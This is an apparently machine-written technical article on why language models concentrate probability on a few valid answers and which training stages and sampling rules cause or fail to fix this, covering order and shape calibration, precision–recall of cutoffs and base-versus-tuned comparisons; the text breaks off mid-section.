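# Which training stages distort the token distributions of language models, and which objectives might preserve valid alternatives

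## Token distributions, valid alternatives and the stages of training

A large language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling program draws one of them. Many requests have many acceptable answers, yet the probability is often concentrated on one or two. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world", and the great majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile".

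Random numbers show the same pattern. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of calls. When they added the instruction "Do not pick 42", it returned 37 in 52% of calls. The tasks that produce this repetition vary by model. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept producing the same four-digit PIN, while most of the other models tested came close to an even spread.

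Valparaíso is a good answer, but thousands of other good answers almost never appear. The same problem occurs when people use models to write stories, generate training data or search for solutions. Developers train these models in several stages, and nobody has yet settled how much each stage contributes to this problem.

### From tokens to whole answers

A token may be a word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, which form the next-token distribution.

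The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_d \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{d-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *d* is the length of the answer in tokens, and the *y*s are its tokens in order. If a model gives "San" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, and "Francisco" a probability of 0.5 after "San", the answer "San Francisco" has a probability of 0.1.

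Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used this rule to compute the exact probability of every integer a model could return, without sampling. Because the text "1" is also the beginning of "17", each product needs a further factor for the probability that the model stops there. "17" with a space in front is usually a different token from "17" without one, so Ansari added the probabilities of the two spellings. For the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 4B, with the range set to 1–30 and the reply already opened with "Answer: ", the probability of 17 was 1.000.

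### Temperature and cutoff rules

Two kinds of setting change the distribution after the model has computed the logits. The first is temperature, *T*, which divides every logit before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens.

In practice, raising the temperature can flatten a distribution only so far. On some test prompts, Jang and colleagues found a gap of more than 14 between the two highest logits, which means odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split requires a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be near 17. The API they used allows at most 2.

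A cutoff rule drops the low-ranked tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. Without a cutoff, if tokens that would ruin an answer hold 1% of the probability at every step, a 500-token answer avoids all of them less than 1% of the time. Reflection used top-p at 0.99 even while training Beam by reinforcement learning, because a single improbable token can ruin a long piece of work.

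Cutoff rules such as top-p make a narrow distribution slightly narrower, but they aren't the main cause. Ansari measured how uneven each model's number choices were by the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make them even. Top-p at 0.95 added a median of 0.035 to that share, and the rest was already in the model's own distribution.

Users cannot adjust these settings on some recent models. The documentation for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 marks temperature and top-p as fixed. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k among the settings that Anthropic's model ignores. For such models, any remedy has to come from the prompt or training.

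### The stages of training

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient guide to the sequence of training stages because the Allen Institute for AI has published their data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence step by step.

Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code, academic papers and similar material. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected mix, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. A further step trains the model to handle long documents. The result is called the base model, and all later training is called post-training.

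Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix. A base model trained this way has already been trained on some of what post-training teaches, so comparing it with its tuned successor won't show any narrowing that midtraining caused.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, trains the base model on prompts paired with example answers. The loss is still next-token prediction, but the text and its source are different. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, other post-trained models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the roughly 2.3 million answers, so the new model learned partly by imitating their output.

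Preference optimization trains on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these pairs and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, the team took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. They did not have a judge compare the two answers, assuming instead that the larger model would usually do better.

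Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on prompts whose answers a program can check. The model generates answers, and training makes the ones that pass more probable. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, describes RLVR as replacing RLHF's learned reward model with a fixed rule-based verifier. Olmo 3's version used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and a language model judged the answers that no program could check. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning often include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model.

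Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, is usually part of these stages rather than a separate one. Safety prompts make up about 4% of the SFT prompts for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model and about 6% of the DPO prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making about 5% of the SFT data refusals was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. Because safety data is mixed with other training data, researchers often lack saved versions of the model from just before and just after safety training to compare.

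The stages can also branch. Reflection trained two experts from one base model, one for agentic work and one for alignment and safety, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning. It then merged them by distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of others. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the alignment and safety expert's SFT data and 5% of its reinforcement learning mix.

### Validity, diversity and two kinds of calibration

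To say that a stage damages the distribution, one needs a standard for an undamaged one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues start from the set *V* of all valid answers to a prompt, meaning the acceptable ones. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to this set. Diversity describes how evenly the model spreads that probability within the set:

$$\text{Div} = \frac{e^{H}}{|V|}$$

*H* is the entropy of the distribution over valid answers, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Entropy, the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the options, measures how spread out a distribution is, and its exponential is the effective number of options. Dividing that exponential by the number of valid answers gives a score that reaches 1 when all of them are equally likely. The formula assumes that all valid answers are equally good, which is reasonable for random digits but rather doubtful for short stories,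 which vary in quality.

At a single step, a token is valid if it can still lead to a valid answer. A distribution has order calibration if every valid token ranks at or above every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. For example, when asked for a random US state, a model whose tokens are whole words should give "New" four times the probability of "Texas", because four states begin with "New". Perfect shape calibration implies order calibration, because it gives invalid tokens zero probability, but the reverse does not hold.

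For example, a prompt might have three valid one-token answers, A, B and C, to which a model gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05. Two invalid tokens, X and Y, get 0.08 and 0.02. Validity is the total probability of the valid answers, 0.90. Rescaled to sum to one, the valid probabilities are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.06 (rounded), and their entropy is 0.65. Diversity is the exponential of this entropy, 1.92, divided by the number of valid answers, which gives about 0.64. Order calibration fails because X, which is invalid, has a higher probability than C, which is valid. Shape calibration fails because A, B and C each lead to one answer and should be equally probable, but A is fourteen times as probable as C.

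The sampling settings move these numbers about without repairing either fault:

| Setting | A | B | C | X | Y | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Top-k, *k* = 4 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

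Raising the temperature makes C more likely, but it also makes the invalid tokens X and Y more likely. A tight cutoff removes both invalid tokens but also removes C, because any cutoff loose enough to keep C also keeps X.

Now suppose that C and X swap probabilities, so that C has 0.08 and X has 0.05. The order is now right, and top-k with *k* = 3 keeps exactly the valid tokens. Validity is 1.00, but diversity is still only 0.68 because A dominates as before. With the cutoff in place, a user can raise the temperature as far as they like, and diversity rises towards 1 without any loss of validity. A user who knows where to cut can do this when the distribution has only a shape fault, but not when it has an order fault.

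The example also illustrates valid support, the set of valid answers with a usable amount of probability. How much is usable depends on the number of samples. At a probability of 0.05, C is missing from about a third of batches of twenty samples.

Order and shape calibration compare the tokens available at one step with each other. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their use of "calibration" has no direct connection with the literature on confidence calibration, the more familiar sense of the word. Confidence calibration concerns whether stated probabilities match how often answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. That works for quiz questions, where one answer is true. But a model asked for a city could name Valparaíso every time and still be perfectly calibrated in this sense, because Valparaíso is always a correct answer.

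### What the common metrics can detect

Few studies measure order and shape directly, because doing so requires knowing which answers are valid. Most rely on metrics that don't require this knowledge and therefore can't distinguish valid answers from invalid ones.

Entropy over the whole next-token distribution is the simplest measure. In the example it is 0.96, equivalent to 2.6 equally likely tokens. A low value can indicate a shape fault, but only if we already know that the prompt has many valid answers. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, entropy should be near zero. Entropy cannot detect an order fault because it depends only on the probabilities, not on which token has which. Swapping the probabilities of C and X removes the order fault, and swapping those of A and X instead lowers validity from 0.90 to 0.28, but entropy stays at 0.96 in both cases.

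The branching factor extends the idea to whole answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as the exponential of the average entropy per token and interpret it as the effective number of plausible next steps. They estimate it from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For long answers, they replace the average entropy with the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model produced, which takes less computation, and they show that the two converge as the text gets longer.

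Like entropy, the branching factor does not reflect the order in which a model ranks tokens, and "plausible" here means probable to the model, which is not the same as valid. Yang and colleagues mostly used top-p sampling at 0.9, which in the example keeps A, B and X and discards C. The branching factor of that step would be about 2.1, counting the invalid token X and omitting the valid token C. The branching factor is still a sound measure of concentration, and a large fall between two versions of a model on the same open-ended prompts is fair evidence that the distribution's shape has changed.

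Embedding similarity works on finished texts. A separate model converts each answer into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compute embedding diversity as the average of one minus the cosine similarity, over all pairs among *n* answers:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\bigr)$$

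This score can reveal a shape fault at the level of meaning that entropy misses, such as twenty stories with different wording but the same plot. It can also mislead, because a few nonsensical answers lie far from the others and raise the score. It covers only sampled text, where a valid token at rank 500, below hundreds of invalid ones, will hardly ever appear. To find an order fault, a researcher has to label the candidate tokens at a step as valid or invalid and then check where each one ranks.

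## Measuring which tokens are valid and where they rank

Banayeeanzade and colleagues label tokens as valid or invalid on open-ended prompts, where nobody can list the valid answers. They fix a prompt and the text so far, and take the model's ranked list of next tokens. They force one candidate from the list into the text, whatever its rank, and let the model finish the answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every later step. A judge model scores the finished answer, and that score determines the candidate's label.

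The judge was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 on grammar, on sense and relevance, and overall. A token counted as valid only if it scored at least 9 on all three. The judge was told to be strict, for example by treating any non-English text as a grammatical error, but not to penalize answers that broke off mid-sentence.

One prompt asked for a short story, and the text so far was the single token "In". These are some of the candidates for the next token:

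| Rank | How the story then began | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In 2045, the last library | 10 |
| 43 | Inedible, the clock on the wall | 8 |
| 201 | In Obsidian City | 10 |
| 208 | Ineeded to write a story | 7 |
| 507 | Inebriated by the scent of rain | 10 |
| 10,002 | In Eco-Station 42 | 10 |
| 23,606 | In gone, the clock struck thirteen | 7 |
| 35,007 | In Darth Vader's castle | 10 |

The token "Darth" leads to a decent story about a droid guarding a flower, while "eeded", ranked almost 35,000 places higher, leads to a typing error. This is an order fault regardless of how reliable the judge is.

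### Precision and recall at every cutoff

Once the tokens have labels, a researcher can measure precision and recall at every possible cutoff. Precision is the fraction of retained tokens that are valid. Recall is the fraction of valid answers that a sampler can still reach, so a valid token that begins many answers counts for more than one that begins few.

The earlier example with five tokens had the ranking A, B, X, C, Y, with X and Y invalid. Keeping the top two tokens gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Keeping three admits X, which lowers precision to 2/3 and leaves recall unchanged. Keeping four raises recall to 1, but precision is only 3/4. No cutoff can score 1 on both when the ranking has an order fault, as this one does with X above C.

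Banayeeanzade and colleagues moved the cutoff from rank 1 to rank 80,000 for one step of a story by Qwen3.5-35B. Precision fell sharply within the first ranks, while recall was still rising slowly far down the list. This tradeoff limits nearly every sampling rule in use. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) classifies thirteen rules, eleven of which keep an unbroken block of top-ranked tokens. The exceptions are locally typical sampling, which can drop even the most probable token, and Top-W, which also uses the tokens' embeddings.

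Precision counts every retained token equally, however improbable it is. An invalid token with a probability of one in a million lowers precision as much as one with a probability of one in ten. So precision equals validity only if the sampler chooses evenly among the retained tokens, as it does with a cutoff followed by a very high temperature. At ordinary temperatures, most of the invalid tokens in a long list almost never appear. The precision–recall curve therefore indicates how much variety a user could recover by flattening the distribution, but it is a poor measure of how often the model makes mistakes at its normal settings.

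Human writing can be used to check recall without a judge. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) treated every token that a human writer had chosen as acceptable and looked up its rank in five open models. The median rank was 1 or 2, but some tokens ranked so low that the mean was between 50 and 155. Top-k with *k* = 10 would have excluded about 18% of the writers' tokens, and *k* = 50 about 8%.

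That is a much milder result, partly because the two measures weight tokens differently. The measure based on human text gives common choices more weight because writers make them more often. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that all valid answers are equally desirable, so thousands of openings like "In Darth Vader's castle" can outweigh a handful of ordinary ones. Low recall therefore matters less to someone who wants text like a typical writer's than to someone who wants to explore every possible story.

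But human text can't be used to identify invalid tokens. For a given beginning of a text, *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) estimates the right cutoff as the smallest one that includes every token that follows that beginning in a reference corpus. It deliberately ignores invalid tokens above the cutoff, on the grounds that truncation cannot remove them and that most invalid tokens are in the tail anyway. The judge is used to find the invalid tokens above the cutoff.

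### How reliable the labels are

Three of the paper's authors scored 100 generated answers with the judge's rubric. Their agreement was 0.759 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's valid and invalid labels matched the human ones 80.9% of the time. Replacing Qwen with GPT-5.4 as the judge changed 26.6% of the labels.

Errors at this rate matter because random mislabelling looks like a fault in the model's ranking. Suppose a model ranked every valid token above every invalid one, and a judge got a fifth of the labels wrong at random. Measured precision among the valid tokens would be about 0.8. Below them, a fifth of the invalid tokens would be labelled valid, so measured recall would keep rising down the list. Random errors can't account for "Darth" and "eeded", but they probably make the averaged curves look worse than the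 true ones.

Precision also depends on the score threshold for counting a token as valid, and a lower threshold would raise it at every cutoff. The story that began "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" scored 8, so its token counted as invalid, though many readers would accept it as the start of a surreal story.

Greedy completion could also mislabel a token, since a token that leads to a bad greedy answer might lead to a good answer by another route. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore repeated the labelling with ten sampled completions per token. The curves hardly changed, so greedy decoding seems to be a fair shortcut. But the model under test still wrote all the completions, so a token's label depends partly on how well that model can complete an answer after an odd beginning.

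### How losses multiply over an answer

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also applied the method to three consecutive tokens. At each step they took every tenth candidate from the top 1,000, which gave 100 candidates per step and a million branches over the three steps. They did this ten times, each time starting at a random point in the answer to a random prompt from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests. For each step they computed the best precision that any cutoff could achieve at each level of recall. This trade-off worsened with each step, even in the most favourable cases.

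Part of that decline may come from the labelling. A token counts as valid if at least one finished answer that contains it is valid. A first-step token can lead to 10,000 finished answers, a second-step token to 100, and a third-step token to one. Earlier tokens are therefore more likely to count as valid, so their precision would be higher even if the model ranked tokens equally well at every step.

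The case for compounding doesn't depend on that decline, because losses multiply even when every step is equally good. If a cutoff has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.80 at each of three steps, it has a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.51 over all three. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that this decomposition is exact for a sampler that picks evenly among the retained tokens:

$$\text{Precision of the whole answer} = \prod_{t=1}^{d} \alpha_t, \qquad \text{Recall of the whole answer} = \prod_{t=1}^{d} \beta_t$$

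α*ₜ* is the average precision at step *t* over texts that are still valid when they reach that step. β*ₜ* is the average recall at step *t* over the valid answers that earlier cutoffs have not removed.

Their first theorem concerns hard steps, where any high-precision cutoff loses at least a fixed share of the valid answers. Suppose an answer has 50 hard steps, and at each one any cutoff with a precision of at least 0.99 loses at least a fifth of the remaining valid answers. If a user wants 90% of answers to be valid, at most ten steps can have a precision below 0.99, because eleven would bring the overall precision below 0.99^11, or about 0.895. The other forty steps each lose at least a fifth, so at most 0.8^40 of all valid answers, or about one in 7,500, remain reachable.

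In general, write the loss at a step as −ln α*ₜ* for precision and −ln β*ₜ* for recall. A step is hard if a precision loss of at most η forces a recall loss of at least ρ. With *m* hard steps and a required validity of 1 − δ,

$$\text{Recall} \le \exp\left(-\rho\left(m - \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)_{+}\right)$$

where the plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. Recall therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of hard steps.

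The theorem doesn't determine how many hard steps a real answer has, and three consecutive tokens are weak evidence about a 500-token story. Recall is also a fraction of a set that grows exponentially with length. One in 7,500 of all possible stories is still an enormous number, so low recall alone would not make a model generate the same story repeatedly. Its probability would also have to be concentrated on a few stories.

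Evidence on longer texts measures quality rather than recall. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports a test in which every model had to write 16,000 tokens and a judge scored the text window by window. At temperature 2, top-p and top-k produced incoherent text from the first paragraph, scoring 1 to 2 out of 10. Top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit, started at 5.1, nearly the same as at temperature 1. Temperature scales the logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at any temperature.

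The paper attributes failures in long texts to small sampling errors that accumulate, which fits the multiplication argument. But at temperature 1, scores fell from about 5 to about 2.5 under every cutoff rule. Since the choice of rule made so little difference there, something other than the cutoff may cause much of the decline.

### What an oracle filter recovers

To test whether the excluded tokens lead to different texts or only to different first words, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built an oracle, a sampler with information that no real sampler has. For the first two tokens of each answer, it drew only from tokens the labelling procedure marked as valid, and then the model continued normally. They compared it with ordinary sampling rules. For each rule, they tried a grid of temperatures and cutoffs and reported the most diverse setting with a validity of at least 0.8.

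| Sampling method | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Self-BLEU measures how much the answers share short runs of words. Choosing just two tokens well made the answers more varied in meaning than the best cutoff rule did, but only slightly more varied in wording than top-k did. However, the oracle's embedding diversity had a spread of 0.15, about twice its lead over top-k.

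The gap that Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute specifically to order faults probably also includes diversity lost to shape faults. Their oracle picked evenly from 1,000 valid first tokens, so it also removed any unevenness among them, which is a shape fault. An oracle that kept the model's own relative probabilities for the valid tokens would separate the two effects.

### Why temperature cannot fix the shape

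The paper bases its description of the distribution's shape on logits from three post-trained models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Across various tasks, the sorted logits fell roughly linearly with rank over the top ranks, then much more slowly, with the logarithm of the rank. After the softmax, each token in the head therefore has a roughly fixed fraction of the probability of the one above it, while probabilities in the tail fall so gradually that its many tokens together hold a non-negligible share. The next section considers why pretraining would produce such a tail.

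Banayeeanzade and colleagues note on their project page that invalid tokens make up most of the tail and so gain the most when the temperature rises. Suppose that at temperature 1, 150,000 tail tokens each have a hundred-millionth of the top token's probability. Together they have only 0.0015 times the top token's probability. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of each token's ratio to the top token. Each tail token then has a ten-thousandth of the top token's probability, and together they have 15 times as much as the top token. A valid alternative that began at 1% of the top token's probability rises only to 10%.

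The second theorem shows that using temperature to keep answers valid makes the probabilities of the valid tokens unequal, even without a heavy tail and with perfect order. It assumes that every token has *q* times the probability of the one ranked above it, that the valid tokens occupy the top ranks, and that the number of valid tokens depends only on the position in the answer. If *v* tokens are valid at a step, the invalid ones have a combined probability of *q*^*v*. For the whole answer to be valid with probability at least 1 − ε, that combined probability can be at most ε at every step. So *q* must be small enough that the valid tokens also have unequal probabilities.

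With ten valid digits and a required validity of 99%, *q*¹⁰ can be at most 0.01, so *q* is at most 0.63. The first digit is then at least 63 times as probable as the tenth, and diversity at that step is at most 0.56. Over three digits the limit is 0.18, and over ten it is 0.003. The general result is

$$\text{Div} \le e^{-m\,c(\varepsilon)}$$

where *m* is now the number of steps with at least two valid tokens. The constant *c*(ε) is positive and approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero, so under very strict validity the limit is close to halving diversity at every such step.

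The theorem depends on the smooth decline in probability. If probability dropped steeply between the last valid token and the first invalid one, a moderate increase in temperature could even out the valid tokens while adding little probability to invalid ones. The theorem also applies only to temperature. When all valid tokens rank above the invalid ones, a cutoff between the two groups avoids the limit.

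### Random digits and US states

When a task has a known set of valid answers, no judge is needed to decide which outputs are valid. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for two, three or four random digits and computed the exact probability of every possible sequence. All 1,000 three-digit sequences are valid and should be equally likely, but a few were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. Raising the temperature moved some probability to the less likely valid sequences, but moved more to invalid text. This trade-off was steeper for longer sequences, as the theorem predicts. Shape faults can appear even when there are only two valid answers. Jang and colleagues asked a model for a coin flip 200 times, and it returned heads 85% of the time.

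A different oracle tests the ranking of tokens separately from the shape of the distribution in these tasks. It is given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they are, and keeps that many of the top-ranked tokens. If every valid token ranks above every invalid one, it keeps exactly the valid tokens, and a high temperature can then spread the probability among them. If the results still fall clearly short, either an invalid token outranks a valid one or the temperatures tried were too low.

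When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to name a random US state, this oracle scored 1.0 on both validity and diversity. The model ranked the tokens correctly, and top-k, top-p and min-p fell short only because none of them cut off the distribution at the boundary between valid and invalid tokens. Order faults therefore don't occur on every prompt, and they may be less common when the valid answers form a short, familiar list than when the prompt asks for a story.

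The results for random digits are harder to interpret. The main text reports that the oracle did not immediately achieve high diversity for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and concludes that order and shape faults occur together. The appendix covers four model families and reports that the oracle often came close to the ideal, which would mean the main problem is that the standard rules choose poor cutoffs. These findings can both be true if Llama was one of the weaker cases, but the appendix has broader evidence, which suggests that shape faults matter more than order faults.

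The task that constrained the sum of the digits gave clearer signs that the model ranks some invalid tokens above valid ones, because even the oracle stayed well short of the ideal in the appendix's results. This task is harder because the model has to do arithmetic to rank the valid tokens first. For example, if three digits may add up to at most 12 and the first two are 4 and 5, only 0, 1, 2 and 3 are valid for the third. However, the main text describes sequences whose sum equals a target, while the printed prompt asks for a sum of "at most" the target. If the scoring required equality, it would have counted many correct replies as invalid and made the ranking look worse than it was.

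Order faults also appeared among whole answers. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues sorted solutions to a programming problem from the LiveCodeBench benchmark by probability, correct and incorrect solutions were mixed together.

### Base models and post-trained models

Most of these tests used post-trained models, so they can't show which stage of training caused the faults. The exception is a comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, which covers nine sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models and includes some base models. They plotted each model's average area under the precision–recall frontier and its average recall at a precision of 0.8. The area grew slightly with model size, but recall stayed low and varied irregularly, so larger models did not reliably recover more valid answers at that precision.

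The plots give base models their own symbol, but the discussion covers only model size, with no conclusion about training stages. The data could hardly support one, because each model's score is an average over just three random positions and queries. Even if a base model and its tuned version were tested on the same three, and the tuned version did worse on all of them, a two-sided sign test would give a *p*-value of 0.25. For a 95% confidence interval from a paired t-test to exclude zero, the average difference would have to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the three differences. If that standard deviation were 0.1, only a gap in recall of more than about 0.25 would be statistically significant.

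The method also has a bias that testing more positions would not remove. Each model completes its own answers, and a base model has had less training in following requests. It may drift off topic after a valid token, and the judge would then label that token invalid. A base model could therefore score worse than its tuned version even if it ranks the tokens just as well. Using one fixed model to complete the answers for both versions would remove most of this bias. Even then, comparing base and finished models would measure only the combined effect of post-training, without separating supervised fine-tuning from preference optimization or reinforcement learning.

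The evidence on the shape of the distribution is much firmer. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on random integers from 1 to 30, using exact probabilities. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model spread probability less evenly across the numbers. The share of probability that would have to move to make the numbers equally likely rose least for SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most for Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966, where the maximum possible is 0.967.

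Tuning could improve validity at the same time. The base version of Gemma 3 1B gave only 34% of its probability to a bare number in the range, while the tuned version gave nearly all of it. Yet the share that would have to move rose from 0.178 to 0.964. The base models saw two worked examples, which may have encouraged variety, while the tuned models saw a chat request with the reply already started. This difference in prompts is unlikely to account for changes as large as Gemma's. But Ansari measured only the valid numbers, so we can't tell from these figures whether tuning also moved invalid tokens above valid ones.

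## What pretraining teaches a model about alternatives

The base models in Ansari's comparison already spread probability somewhat unevenly over the numbers from 1 to 30. Even perfect pretraining would leave some unevenness, because its loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text.

### Matching the frequencies in the corpus

Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus, and the next token is "tea" 70 times, "coffee" 25 times and "cocoa" 5 times. At each occurrence, the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A model that matches these frequencies has an average loss, or cross-entropy, of 0.75. Giving each drink a probability of one third raises the loss to 1.10, and sharpening the probabilities to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 raises it to 0.91.

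The same holds for any set of frequencies. If *f*ᵥ is the share of occurrences in which token *v* comes next, and *p*ᵥ is the model's probability for it, then

$$-\sum_v f_v \ln p_v = -\sum_v f_v \ln f_v + \sum_v f_v \ln \frac{f_v}{p_v}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the corpus frequencies, which training cannot change, so minimizing cross-entropy means minimizing the second term, the forward KL divergence from the corpus to the model. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* equals *f* for every token. Most long contexts occur only once, so a model has to pool evidence from similar ones. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example of learning that "home" may appear where "house" has appeared.

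Forward KL penalizes omissions far more than additions. If a model cuts the probability of "cocoa" to one in a million and redistributes the difference proportionally among the other tokens, its loss rises by 0.49. If it instead keeps the right proportions but gives 1% of its probability to tokens that never occur there, its loss rises by only 0.01. Under reverse KL, the penalty is only 0.05 for dropping "cocoa" but infinite for the misplaced 1%. Pretraining therefore pushes a model strongly to cover rare alternatives, but only weakly to keep impossible tokens near zero.

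### Where a perfect model of human text would fail

A perfect model of human text would still fail shape calibration, which requires equal probability for every valid answer, because people don't use valid answers equally. This follows from the definitions, though no experiment here tests it. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, quote an example from ProtoQA, a set of questions with several acceptable answers. Asked what people usually do before they leave for work, 43% of respondents said shower and 30% said breakfast. A model that reproduced those shares would match people's answers very well but would be a poor source of varied answers.

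Order calibration could also fail where an error is more common than a rare valid word. On informal web pages, "should of" is probably more frequent than "should forthwith", so a perfect model of those pages would rank the error higher. Context reduces this problem, because the same model would give "should of" a much lower probability after carefully edited prose.

The ideal distribution also depends on which text is included. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) note that the "true" distribution of natural language is not clearly defined and use the distribution behind internet text as a substitute. A developer who adds more textbooks or code to the corpus changes the frequencies that a perfect model would match.

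### Frequencies at the level of meaning

Training a model to match token frequencies may not give it sensible probabilities for whole answers, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different token sequences with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning. It measured calibration by treating the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and comparing it with how often that group was correct.

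More than 650 evaluations tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, trivia and other factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and calibration was about as good in small models as in large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the loss. Suppose a model gives its leading answers 70% probability, but they are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would cut the loss by about 0.02 per question, if each question is treated as a choice between the leading answer and everything else. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

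The adjustment is easy only if the model can estimate its own distribution of answers before it writes the first token, because that estimate determines which first tokens to make less likely. Step-by-step reasoning usually prevents this, and the base models were poorly calibrated when they used it. On grade-school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted.

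These results suggest that pretraining gives the leading answer about the right weight when a question has one correct answer. They concern confidence calibration, so they don't establish that a base model spreads probability evenly over many valid answers. Post-training can undo this calibration. In a comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B, the version trained with DPO after supervised fine-tuning was less well calibrated than both the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning, which also uses cross-entropy.

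### Why entropy rises in long texts

Real models depart from the ideal most visibly when they write at length. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's entropy on its own text with its log loss, another name for cross-entropy, on human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \hat{p}}\left[-\ln \hat{p}(\hat{y})\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\left[-\ln \hat{p}(y)\right]$$

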